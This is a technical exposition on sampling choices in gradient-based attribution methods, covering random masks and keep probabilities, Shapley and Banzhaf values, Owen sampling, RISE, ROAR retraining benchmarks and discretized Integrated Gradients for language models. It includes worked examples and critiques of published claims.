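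They also found that as the number of noisy copies grew, an ordinary classifier's SmoothGrad maps became more similar to a robust classifier's plain gradients, by a factor of up to 1.4 on one measure. They warn that smoothing can make two different networks look alike. The number of copies doesn't change the exact average that SmoothGrad estimates, so the similarity must already be present in the two networks' exact maps, and sampling noise hides it when there are few copies. The warning still applies to anyone who reads the map as a description of the original network, because smoothing removes fine detail in which the two networks may differ.

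Fixing the seed makes a map reproducible but no more accurate. The sampling error in each pixel's score can be estimated without computing more gradients, by dividing the standard deviation of that pixel's gradients by $\sqrt m$. This estimate can fail when important gradients are rare. In the saturating example with $\sigma = 0.5$, all 50 gradients are zero in the third of runs that miss the slope, so both the score and its estimated error are zero.

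## How the distribution of random masks sets the attribution

A random mask leaves each input feature at its actual value with probability $t$, the keep probability, and otherwise replaces it with its baseline value. The average gradient over many masked inputs is an attribution, and the choice of $t$ can reverse the ranking of two features.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if the mask keeps feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so that the masked input has the value $x'_i + z_i(x_i - x'_i)$ for that feature. Let $f(z)$ be the network's output there. The attribution is

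$$a_i(t) = \mathbb E_{z}\left[\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z_i}\right].$$

By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $z_i$ equals $\partial F/\partial x_i$ times the feature's change from the baseline, so this version already includes that factor, unlike the one Luo and colleagues use.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Game theorists have long studied a similar average. They treat the features as players in a game, and a feature's marginal contribution is the rise in output when it joins a set of features already present. The Shapley value, like the Shapley–Shubik method described earlier, averages this contribution over all orders in which the features could join. The Banzhaf value averages it over all subsets of the other features, with every subset equally likely.

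Both values follow from a construction that the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972, the multilinear extension. Write $v(S)$ for the output when the mask keeps exactly the features in $S$. If the mask keeps each feature $j$ independently with probability $p_j$, the expected output is

$$\bar f(p) = \sum_S \;\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-p_j)\;v(S).$$

This function is linear in each $p_i$. Its partial derivative is therefore the expected output with feature $i$ present minus the expected output with it absent, which is the expected marginal contribution. Owen showed that the Shapley value is the integral of this derivative along the diagonal, where all keep probabilities are equal:

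$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

To see why, let every feature arrive at an independent random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $t$, and averaging over $t$ gives the integral. *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) proves the same result by integrating the probability of each subset. A subset of $s$ other features gets the weight $s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$, so every subset size has the same total weight. Fixing $t$ at one half makes all subsets equally likely and gives the Banzhaf value.

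### How the keep probability changes the ranking

Let $f = z_1z_2z_3 + 0.3z_4$, and suppose the mask keeps each feature independently with probability $t$. The first three features raise the output by 1 if all of them are present, and feature 4 raises it by 0.3 on its own. The derivative for feature 1 is $z_2z_3$, which is 1 if the mask keeps both features 2 and 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average is $t^2$. The derivative for feature 4 is always 0.3.

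| Keep probability | Features 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform between 0 and 1 (Shapley) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 2.73 |
| 1 (no masking) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 3.30 |

Feature 1 ranks above feature 4 under the Shapley value and below it under the Banzhaf value. With a fixed keep probability $t$, the two features swap order at $t = 0.55$. The output rises by 1.3 when all the features go from baseline to input, and only the Shapley values in the table sum to 1.3.

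With 50 masks at $t = 0.3$, the score of feature 1 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.91/50} \approx 0.04$, or 45% of its value. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 1,000 masks, but using more masks at this $t$ would not make the score converge to the Shapley value of 0.33.

The gap widens as more features have to act together. If the output rises only when ten features are all present, each gets a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of 0.002. At $t = 0.3$ the score is 0.00002, and at $t = 0.9$ it is 0.39.

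A low keep probability gives higher scores to features that can substitute for each other. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of three features is present. Each feature then matters only when the other two are missing, so its score at keep probability $t$ is $(1-t)^2$. The score is 0.49 at $t = 0.3$. At $t = 1$ the average is just the gradient at the unmasked input, which is 0 because the output is saturated. The Shapley value of each feature is again one third.

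For images, a fixed keep probability also leaves out most subset sizes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and at $t = 0.5$ nearly every mask keeps between 49% and 51%. The average then contains almost no information about how the network behaves when most of the picture is visible, or when very little is. This holds whatever the reason for choosing $t$, such as keeping the masked pictures natural. (Some methods for language models learn their masks instead of drawing them at random.)

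### When gradients differ from marginal contributions

In the example, the average gradient equals the average marginal contribution because $f$ is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. The slope in $z_i$ is therefore the same everywhere between 0 and 1, so it equals the change in output when $z_i$ goes from 0 to 1.

Most networks aren't multilinear, so their average gradient can differ from the marginal contribution. For $f = z_1^2$, the marginal contribution is 1, but the gradient is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input. Masking always sets $z_1$ to one of these two endpoints, so the average gradient is $2t$. This is 0.6 at $t = 0.3$, and it happens to equal 1 at $t = 0.5$ or when $t$ is uniform. For $f = z_1^3$, the average gradient is $3t$, and even a uniform $t$ gives 1.5 instead of 1.

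For a function of one feature, averaging masked gradients over a uniform $t$ amounts to the trapezoid rule with a single step. The earlier ReLU example, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, rises by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 3. Its slope is 1 at the baseline and 0 at the input, so the masked gradients give an attribution of $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ instead of 1. Adding masks doesn't remove this error, because each mask sets the feature to either 0 or 3 and never to a value in between.

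Computing marginal contributions directly, as most work on Shapley values does, would avoid this but takes more computation. For each mask, updating all $n$ features requires $n+1$ forward passes, one for the masked input and one for each feature switched on or off, instead of one forward and one backward pass.

### Scaling all features or keeping a subset

IG also moves the features from baseline to input, but moves them all together. With a black baseline, every pixel of a photograph is at half its original brightness halfway along the path, whereas a mask with $t = 0.5$ leaves about half of the pixels unchanged and turns the rest black.

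For a multilinear function, IG and random masks give the same attribution when $t$ is uniform. In the four-feature example, IG evaluates $z_2z_3$ at $(t,t)$, which gives $t^2$. The masks also give $t^2$ on average, because they keep features 2 and 3 independently, each with probability $t$. IG takes much less computation here, since two Gauss–Legendre points integrate $t^2$ exactly, while 50 masks with random keep probabilities leave a typical error of 0.07. With that error, about a quarter of the runs would rank feature 4 above feature 1.

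Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove that IG and the Shapley–Shubik method agree exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of one feature each. They argue that many business quantities are multilinear. In one of their examples, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the product of the amount it buys, the price and the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each variable's derivative at the final values by its change gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Both IG and the Shapley value give 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

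Outside this class, all three approaches can give different scores. The table uses a uniform keep probability, and each pair lists the scores of features 1 and 2.

| Function | IG | Shapley value | Masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1z_2$ | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| $z_1^2z_2$ | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| $z_1^3 + z_2$ | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.50, 1.00 |

In the second row, the Shapley value is the same for $z_1^2$ as for $z_1$, because the two are equal whenever $z_1$ is 0 or 1. IG gives feature 1 twice as much credit as feature 2 because its path includes the values in between. The masked gradients in that row add up to 1.17, but the output rises by 1, so they lack completeness.

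Sun and Sundararajan also describe how to get from one method to the other. Suppose each feature moves to its final value in many small steps instead of one, and the steps of all the features come in random order. The features then advance at nearly the same pace, and the average result approaches IG as the steps shrink.

### Spreading the masks more evenly

If the target is the Shapley value, the simplest scheme draws a new keep probability $t$ for every mask. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) proposes *Owen sampling*, which takes evenly spaced values of $t$ and draws two masks at each. A variant pairs every mask with its complement, which keeps the features that the mask drops. The complement of a mask with keep probability $t$ has keep probability $1-t$, so the variant needs only half of the values of $t$.

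They tested both versions on a small network that predicts credit card defaults from 15 features, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values. With 2,000 samples each, the mean squared error was $0.56\times10^{-6}$ for random feature orders, $0.32\times10^{-6}$ for Owen sampling and $0.12\times10^{-6}$ for the version with complementary masks. Random orders would need roughly 4.6 times as many samples to match the error of the version with complementary masks.

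Complementary masks work like the mirrored noise patterns in antithetic sampling. For $f = z_1z_2$, the derivative for feature 1 is $z_2$ at the mask and $1-z_2$ at the complement, so every pair averages one half, with no sampling error. The error also cancels for any multilinear function whose features interact only in pairs. *PolySHAP*, which estimates Shapley values by fitting polynomials to a model's outputs on masked inputs, also relates this approach to complementary sampling.

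Pairing each mask with its complement can also increase the error. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three features are present. Feature 1 then matters only if exactly one of the other two is present. A mask meets this condition whenever its complement does, so the typical error is 41% higher than with the same number of independent masks, as it was for mirrored noise in the ripple example.

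Pairing each mask with its complement also changes the quantity being estimated if $t$ is fixed at a value other than one half. At $t = 0.3$, the complements have a keep probability of 0.7, so the score of feature 1 in the four-feature example becomes $(0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29$ instead of 0.09.

Using a fixed grid of $t$ values introduces an error that remains however many masks are drawn at each value. Pollmann and Staudacher prove this with the two-out-of-three function, whose expected marginal contribution, $2t(1-t)$, integrates to one third. Owen sampling at $t$ = 0, 0.5 and 1 averages 0, 0.5 and 0, which gives one sixth. To converge to one third, it needs a finer grid as well as more masks. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) uses the trapezoid rule, which gives one quarter with the same three values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022)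 reports that the trapezoid rule converges better than random values of $t$ but can be more biased with few masks.

Stratified sampling of $t$ removes the bias. In Pollmann and Staudacher's five tests, two on standard games and three on trained models, it was about as accurate as Owen sampling, and both were clearly more accurate than fully random values of $t$. The most accurate scheme in all five tests drew equal numbers of masks for every possible number of kept features, from none to all, without using $t$. It needs enough masks to cover every size, and in a game with 100 players it was reliable only with about 70,000 or more output evaluations.

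Those tests used marginal contributions, but the schemes also work for gradients. The table gives the typical error for feature 1, which has a Shapley value of 0.33 in the four-feature example.

| How to draw 50 masks | Typical error |
|---|---|
| a random $t$ for each mask | 0.067 |
| one $t$ from each of 50 equal intervals | 0.052 |
| 25 random values of $t$, with complementary masks | 0.047 |
| one $t$ from each of 25 equal intervals, with complementary masks | 0.045 |
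| ten masks for each number of kept features, from 0 to 4 | 0.039 |

Stratifying $t$ helps less here than stratifying the position on the path does for IG, where it can change the rate of convergence. Stratifying $t$ removes only the error that comes from $t$. Masks with the same $t$ still differ in which features they keep, and the error from those differences shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$.

### Leverage-based sampling

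In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) refine Owen sampling for cases where each output takes a lot of compute. They explain which features matter to a model's overall accuracy. Their $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model retrained on only the features in $S$, so every new subset requires a full training run.

The method takes 11 or 21 evenly spaced values of $t$ and combines the results with Simpson's rule. At each value, it picks a subset size and then a subset of that size. Ordinary masks with keep probability $t$ mostly keep a share of features close to $t$, because there are so many subsets of that size. Liu and colleagues divide the probability of each size by the number of subsets of that size, which shifts the samples towards very small subsets when $t$ is below one half and very large ones when it is above. There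 are few such subsets and all the features share them, so the program can reuse most of its training runs. In a regression that yields Shapley values, a subset's leverage, which measures how strongly that observation can influence the fit, is also inversely proportional to the number of subsets of the same size.

On a data set about the strength of a building material, with 15 features, the method took 15 seconds and exact Shapley values took 11.5 minutes. Both ranked the top seven features in the same order. The researchers scored each ranking by how much accuracy the model lost as they removed the top features and retrained it. The two scores were almost equal, at 0.5319 and 0.5320. On income data, the method scored higher than exact Shapley values with one of the two models tested, 0.073 against 0.070.

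The method can beat the exact values on this score and still estimate them poorly. Liu and colleagues prove that it gives an unbiased estimate of a different weighted average of marginal contributions, which gives more weight to the smallest and largest subsets. In the four-feature example, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.33, but their default settings give it a score between 0.43 and 0.57, depending on how the program breaks a tie at $t = 0.5$. A budget large enough to cover every subset at every interior value of $t$ gives 0.22, because the method's formula then overweights the middle-sized subsets.

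The time savings come largely from sharing subsets among features, so they would be smaller for gradient-based attributions, where each gradient already covers all the features.

### Coarse masks in RISE

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, uses random masks without gradients. It scores a pixel by the average class probability over the masks that keep it, a summary that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call the "mean when included". With independent masks, this average equals

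$$\mathbb E[f \mid z_i = 1] = \mathbb E[f] + (1-t)\,\frac{\partial \bar f}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t).$$

The first term is the same for every feature, so at its keep probability of 0.5, RISE ranks the features in the same order as their Banzhaf values. In the four-feature example, feature 1 scores 0.40 and feature 4 scores 0.425. A feature that the network ignores would score 0.275 instead of zero.

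Like C-LIME, RISE uses only the network's outputs, so its estimates are noisier than averages of gradients. With 50 masks, the difference of 0.025 between the two scores has a typical error of 0.08. RISE would need about seven times as many masks as the gradient average to separate the two features equally well.

Petsiuk and colleagues reduce this noise with coarse masks. They draw a 7 by 7 grid of random cells, enlarge it smoothly to cover the 224 by 224 pixel image, and shift it by a random amount. This reduces the number of possible patterns before the shift from $2^{50176}$ to $2^{49}$. They still used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and some maps remained noisy, especially for objects of varying sizes. The cells are about 32 pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels mostly appear and disappear together, and the map blurs details smaller than a cell.

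Coarse masks would change a gradient average too. Suppose features 2 and 3 in the four-feature example lie in the same cell, so that each mask keeps both or neither. At $t = 0.3$, the derivative for feature 1 is then 1 for 30% of the masks instead of 9%. With 50 masks, the relative error falls from 45% to 22%, but the score being estimated rises from 0.09 to 0.30, the same as feature 4's score.

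## Whether samples should resemble natural images

Changing the keep probability can reverse a ranking, so anyone who uses random masks needs a reason for the value they choose. Luo and colleagues base theirs on information theory. They argue that an explanation is more certain when it shares more information with the image it explains, and that gradients sampled from natural-looking images share the most. They recommend dropping 60% to 80% of the pixels at random, a keep probability of 0.2 to 0.4.

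### The argument and the method

Luo and colleagues define "explanation certainty" as $\Pr(x\mid z)$, the probability of the input $x$ given its attribution map $z$, for a known network and class. They relate it to the mutual information between the two,

$$I(x;z) = H(x) - H(x\mid z).$$

The entropy $H(x)$ measures the uncertainty about the image before seeing the map, and $H(x\mid z)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They claim that $\Pr(x\mid z) \ge e^{-H(x\mid z)}$, so the lower bound on certainty is higher when the map shares more information with the image. They then look for the sampling distribution that maximises this shared information, $I(x;z)$, and conclude that it is the distribution of natural images.

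To approximate that distribution, they use random masks with a black baseline. The map is the average size of the gradient over the masked copies $\hat x$:

$$z = \mathbb E_{\hat x}\big[\,|\nabla_{\hat x} f(\hat x, y)|\,\big],$$

where $f(\hat x, y)$ is the network's score for class $y$. Their intuition is that photographs are redundant, so people can still recognise objects with 80% of the pixels missing. SmoothGrad's noise, by contrast, adds content that natural images don't have.

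### The experiments on ImageNet networks

Luo and colleagues first checked whether a network responds to masked images as it does to natural ones. They recorded the second-to-last layer's activations (embeddings) in a ResNet50 for 1,000 masked images, 1,000 noisy images, and 1,000 images with scaled brightness, the stand-in for natural images. When they projected the embeddings using cosine-kernel PCA, the masked images lined up with the brightness-scaled ones, but the noisy images did not.

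This is weak evidence, because a projection can place very different embeddings close together. The brightness-scaled images also create a problem for the theory. IG with a black baseline samples exactly such images, so under the theory its samples should be ideal, but IG shared less information with the input than the masks did. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among IG's samples, although their theory has no term for variety.

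Next, they varied the dropping probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The average gradient size and the mutual information both peaked between 0.6 and 0.8, and other architectures showed the same pattern. They interpret the larger gradients as a sign that the network extracts more relevant features. But the gradients could also be larger because the output is often less saturated when some pixels are missing. A large gradient would then show that the output is sensitive at the masked image, not that the image looks natural.

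The main comparison used 100 random ImageNet photographs. The masks had higher mutual information than the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and IG on every network tested. But Luo and colleagues had also used mutual information to choose the dropping probability, and it was the only measure of quality in their quantitative evaluation.

In their last experiment, they fine-tuned the ResNet50 on 40,000 images with random Gaussian noise and brightness changes. The noise-based maps got worse, which they attribute to the network learning to ignore the noise. In Smilkov and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet, by contrast, training with noise made the maps sharper, and combining it with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. Both groups judged the maps by eye.

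The fine-tuning result is also hard to reconcile with the argument about distributions. Training on noisy images makes noisy copies more similar to the network's training data. If that similarity were what mattered, SmoothGrad's maps should have improved.

### Errors in the proof

The lower bound on certainty depends on the inequality

$$\iint \log p(x\mid z)\,dx\,dz \;\ge\; \iint p(x,z)\,\log p(x\mid z)\,dx\,dz,$$

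which Luo and colleagues credit to Hölder's inequality. Hölder's inequality doesn't imply this, and it fails when the conditional density is close to zero somewhere. The left side counts the logarithm there in full, while the right side gives it almost no weight.

For example, let a pixel $x$ and its score $z$ both lie between 0 and 1, with $z$ uniform. Suppose $p(x\mid z)$ is 1.99 when $x$ and $z$ are in the same half of the range and 0.01 otherwise. The left side is then −1.96 and the right side is 0.66.

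For values between 0 and 1, the inequality is always reversed, except when both sides are zero. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, which is $\log 1 = 0$ here, so the left side is never positive. The right side measures how far the conditional densities are from uniform, so it is never negative.

A weaker version of the bound is still true. Averaged over images and their maps,

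$$\mathbb E\big[p(x\mid z)\big] \;\ge\; e^{\mathbb E[\log p(x\mid z)]} = e^{-H(x\mid z)},$$

because the exponential function is convex. Mutual information therefore does limit how low the average certainty can be, though not the certainty for any single image.

A more serious problem with the search for the best distribution is that Luo and colleagues maximise the average information in the single gradients instead of the information in the averaged map. They say the average is at least as large, but a distribution that maximises an upper bound on the map's information need not maximise that information itself.

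An average of gradients can carry more information than each gradient does alone. Suppose one mask gives a gradient of 0 or 1 depending on whether a bird's beak is visible, and another gives 0 or 2 depending on whether its wings are. If all four combinations are equally likely, each gradient carries one bit of information. Their average is 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5, which identifies the combination and so carries two bits.

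The conclusion also fails by its own criterion, mutual information. Sampling from all natural images means using the same samples for every input. The formula then gives every photograph of a goldfinch the same map, which is the average gradient of the goldfinch score over all natural images. For a known class, this map contains no information about the input, so the supposed optimum gives the lowest possible mutual information. Masking avoids this only because its samples are masked copies of the input photograph.

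The proof also assumes that pixels are independent. If they were, dropping 70% of them would destroy 70% of the information, and the redundancy that motivates the method wouldn't exist.

### Information about the image or about the network

Even a correct proof would leave open whether mutual information with the input is the right goal. A map that copies the input image maximizes this mutual information but explains nothing about the network.

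Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, use a more suitable measure, the information that an attribution map carries about the network once the input image is known. A copy of the image scores zero because it would be the same for every network. They also prove that processing a map without access to the network or the image, for instance by blurring it, can't increase this information.

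### How well networks read masked images

A masked photograph can contain enough information to classify it even when an ordinary network can't use that information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the useful information.

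Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, kept the hidden layers of an ordinary ResNet50 and retrained only its last layer on masked images. The table compares accuracies from the extended version of their paper (2025) with those of Hooker and colleagues' fully retrained networks.

| Pixels removed at random | Only the last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
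|---|---|---|
| none (original network) | 76.1% | 76.7% |
| 10% | 60.9% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 38.1% | 69.1% |
| 70% | 26.8% | 67.1% |
| 90% | 13.0% | 63.5% |

The last layer receives the same kind of embeddings that Luo and colleagues projected. If images with 70% of their pixels masked had embeddings close to those of natural images, a retrained last layer should classify them well, but it reached only 27% accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained it for ten passes through a tenth of the training images, so longer training might narrow the gap, though closing it would require a gain of 40 percentage points.

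Masking larger areas can make a network predict classes that resemble the mask. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". With a quarter of the image masked, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, largely avoided the problem when the researchers removed the patches from its input instead of blacking them out.

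### Retraining as a test of attribution maps

Hooker and colleagues developed their retraining experiment into a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain). For every training and test image, it replaces the pixels that an attribution method scores highest, then trains new networks on the altered images. A better attribution method should lower the new networks' accuracy more. Retraining is meant to separate the accuracy lost because information was removed from the accuracy lost because the network was unfamiliar with altered images.

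With 90% of the pixels removed on ImageNet, accuracy was 63.5% when the pixels were selected at random, 66.8% when they were selected by the plain gradient and 68.2% when they were selected by IG. Removing important pixels should lower accuracy, so both methods did worse than random selection. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random selection, but squaring each gradient before averaging over the noisy copies lowered accuracy to 11.1%.

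The squared version uses the same kind of noisy copies as ordinary SmoothGrad, so unnatural samples can't be the whole reason for ordinary SmoothGrad's poor result. The formula Luo and colleagues use with masks also removes the signs before averaging, so comparing it with ordinary SmoothGrad, which keeps them, would mix the effect of the samples with the effect of the signs.

But ROAR has its own biases. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map with a Gaussian filter improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network. Removing compact regions lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels, because the neighbours of a scattered pixel carry similar information. On a data set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 62% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, and 5% when the removed pixels formed one random rectangle.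 Part of the squared version's success could come from the shape of its masks, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tends to remove whole objects.

Cai and colleagues identify a different bias, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores remain and can still reveal the class. In one of their examples, the negative pixels of a handwritten 7 form a 1, and a retrained network can learn to associate that shape with 7.

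Even pixels that support the class can get negative attributions. Suppose two classes both have a score of 1, and a feature raises the first score to 1.5 and the second to 3. The softmax probability of the first class falls from 50% to 18%, so the feature gets a negative attribution for that probability.

Their remedy is to keep the highest-scored pixels and remove the rest, so higher accuracy is better. On STL10, a small photograph collection, removing the top 90% of pixels by IG score gave 60.7% accuracy, about the same as random removal (60.2%). Keeping only the top 10% gave 72.0%.

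The ImageNet experiment retrained only the last layer and combined two tests, one that removes the lowest-scored pixels first and one that removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores first. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, where larger is better.

| Method | Where it computes gradients | ResNet50 | SwinT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | the photograph | 2.8 | −5.0 |
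| SmoothGrad | noisy copies | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| IG | the straight path | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected gradients | paths from varied baselines | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| IG with noise | noisy points around the straight path | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Adding noise to IG's points makes them look less natural, but it gave the best result on both networks. This contradicts the view that unnatural samples generally make maps worse. Some of the gain might come from smoother maps, given the bias that Song and colleagues found in ROAR. Cai and colleagues didn't test gradients of randomly masked images.

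They suggest that IG did badly on SwinT either because of a long saturated stretch or because interacting features cancel. Their example of cancellation is $(x_1-x_2)^2$, for which IG gives both features zero along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. They say that noise reveals such interactions, but it doesn't in this example. If independent noise $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ with mean zero is added to the features, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ along the path is $2(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$, which still averages zero.

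The evidence for the keep-based test is also partly circular, because Cai and colleagues support the test by its ranking IG first on their small data sets, as they expected from theory. The mask can also reveal the class, since it comes from a map computed for that class.

### Training networks with masks

If ordinary networks can't classify masked images reliably, one solution is to train them on masked images. Jain and colleagues removed a random half of the patches during training, and the resulting ResNet's predictions changed much less often when they masked parts of an image.

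Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, apply this idea to text classifiers. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace that share of the words or word parts with a mask symbol. Across 16 data sets, this didn't lower accuracy on unmasked text. However, training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and it sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks.

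They also tested whether the network's internal representations of masked texts were statistically distinguishable from those of the training data. They ran the test separately for each attribution method, because each method chooses which words to mask and its masks can differ from random ones. Masked texts passed consistently only when the network had been trained with masks. Passing doesn't prove the distributions are the same, but the test is more direct than a projection of embeddings. The approach also explains the network that people use, whereas ROAR trains new ones.

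Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that takes less computation than retraining and leaves the network unchanged. In one of their examples, masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changes the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. The correction replaces the list of class scores $s$ with $Ws + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the shift in predicted classes more than retraining did.

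They tested the correction with explanation methods that use outputs, and it would do less for gradients. The gradient of a corrected class score is

$$\nabla (Ws+b)_y = \sum_k W_{yk}\,\nabla s_k .$$

The offset $b$ disappears, leaving a new combination of the old gradients. If the hidden layers process a masked image incorrectly, the resulting errors remain in every $\nabla s_k$.

### What survives of the claim

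Luo and colleagues are right that photographs are redundant and that networks respond differently to masks and noise. It is also reasonable to worry that gradients at inputs unlike the network's training data describe behaviour that rarely matters in use. But images that lack 70% of their pixels are also unlike the data an ordinary ResNet50 is trained on.

Training the network on masked images could make the method's samples resemble its training data, but it would remove the reason for preferring a keep probability of 0.3. If the training data include every masking rate, samples at any rate resemble them, yet different rates still produce different attributions. The choice of rate then depends on the question the user wants to answer. For example, a uniformly random rate gives Shapley values for multilinear functions, and the training scheme of Madsen and colleagues already covers the masks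 this requires.

It is not yet clear whether masks produce better maps than noise. A fair comparison would use a network trained on both kinds of samples, treat the signs of the gradients the same way, and evaluate the maps with a measure that was not used to choose the dropping probability or the noise level.

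## Sampling choices for language models and their internal components

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers called an embedding. IG moves all the embeddings in a straight line from the baseline to the input, then adds up the attributions of each token's numbers to get one score per token. Unlike a photograph at half brightness, which is still a picture, the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding symbol usually corresponds to no word. Such inputs never occur in training, so the gradients there may have little to do with how the model processes real text.

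### Paths through real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. Their algorithm builds the path for each word backwards, from the input to the baseline:

1. Search the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor word. One version picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already between the current word and the baseline.
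2. Keep those coordinates. Replace each of the others with the current word's value, moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline. This gives the next point on the path.
3. Repeat from the anchor word until the path has $m$ points.

The attribution of a coordinate is the sum, over all steps, of its derivative times its change in that step.

This method changes the path, and therefore the integral being estimated. Suppose a text has two words with one coordinate each, and $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The straight path gives each word 0.5. If the anchor words make the path pass through $(0.8, 0.5)$, the first word gets 0.35 and the second 0.65. Both pairs add up to 1, so both paths satisfy completeness.

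The number of points also changes the quantity being estimated, because each extra point adds another anchor word. Sanyal and Ren measured this effect on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The log-odds score in the table is the average change in the log probability of the predicted class after padding replaces the 20% of words with the highest attributions, so lower is better.

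| Points | IG: completeness gap | IG: log-odds | Discretized IG: completeness gap | Discretized IG: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | −0.984 | 2.3% | −1.252 |
| 30 | 3.4% | −0.950 | 4.9% | −1.259 |
| 100 | 1.2% | −0.933 | 9.8% | −1.258 |
| 300 | 0.7% | −0.940 | 11.0% | −1.242 |

More points reduce the gap for IG but increase it for discretized IG, whose path gets longer and harder to integrate. To reduce the gap without moving the path, Sanyal and Ren insert the midpoint between every two neighbouring points. Starting from 30 points, doing this three times lowered the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%. The log-odds score got slightly worse, from −1.259 to −1.181, so discretized IG's better score comes from its target rather than from a more accurate integral.

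It is less clear that closeness to real words explains the improvement. On longer film reviews, the log-odds score was −0.446 for IG and −0.878 for the best version of discretized IG, but anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary reached −0.834. With another model, RoBERTa, the new path passed closer to real words than the straight line did but scored worse on the same reviews. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) raises the further objection that the points on the path can form sentences with a different meaning from the original. This can happen even when each point is close to a word.

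Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, keep the path closer to the straight line. They place evenly spaced points on the line, find an anchor word near each one, and adjust its coordinates as before. The method still estimates a different quantity from IG, and changing the number of points still changes the anchors. The median completeness gap was smaller than with discretized IG in all eight of their comparisons, falling, for example, from 33% to 25% on DistilBERT and from 110% to 15% on the larger BERT.

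However, they also changed the baseline from the padding symbol to the mask symbol, which models like BERT learn to replace with a word. For texts of 100 tokens, this moved the output at the baseline from 1.12 to 0.07. The new baseline changes both the attributions and the output difference that the gap is divided by, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the path. The gaps are also hard to compare between papers. For discretized IG with one round of midpoints, Sanyal and Ren report a gap of 3.7% and Sinha Roy and Kundu one of 33%, though both papers give the same log-odds score of −1.229, so they probably calculate the gap differently.

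### Reference prompts of different lengths

Using whole prompts as baselines causes another problem, because IG needs the same number of tokens at both ends of the path. *XU-RS*, which explains the uncertainty of models that answer multiple-choice medical questions, cuts or pads each reference prompt to the input's length and processes it with the input's token positions. It measures uncertainty as the gap between the highest and lowest probability that the model allows for an answer.

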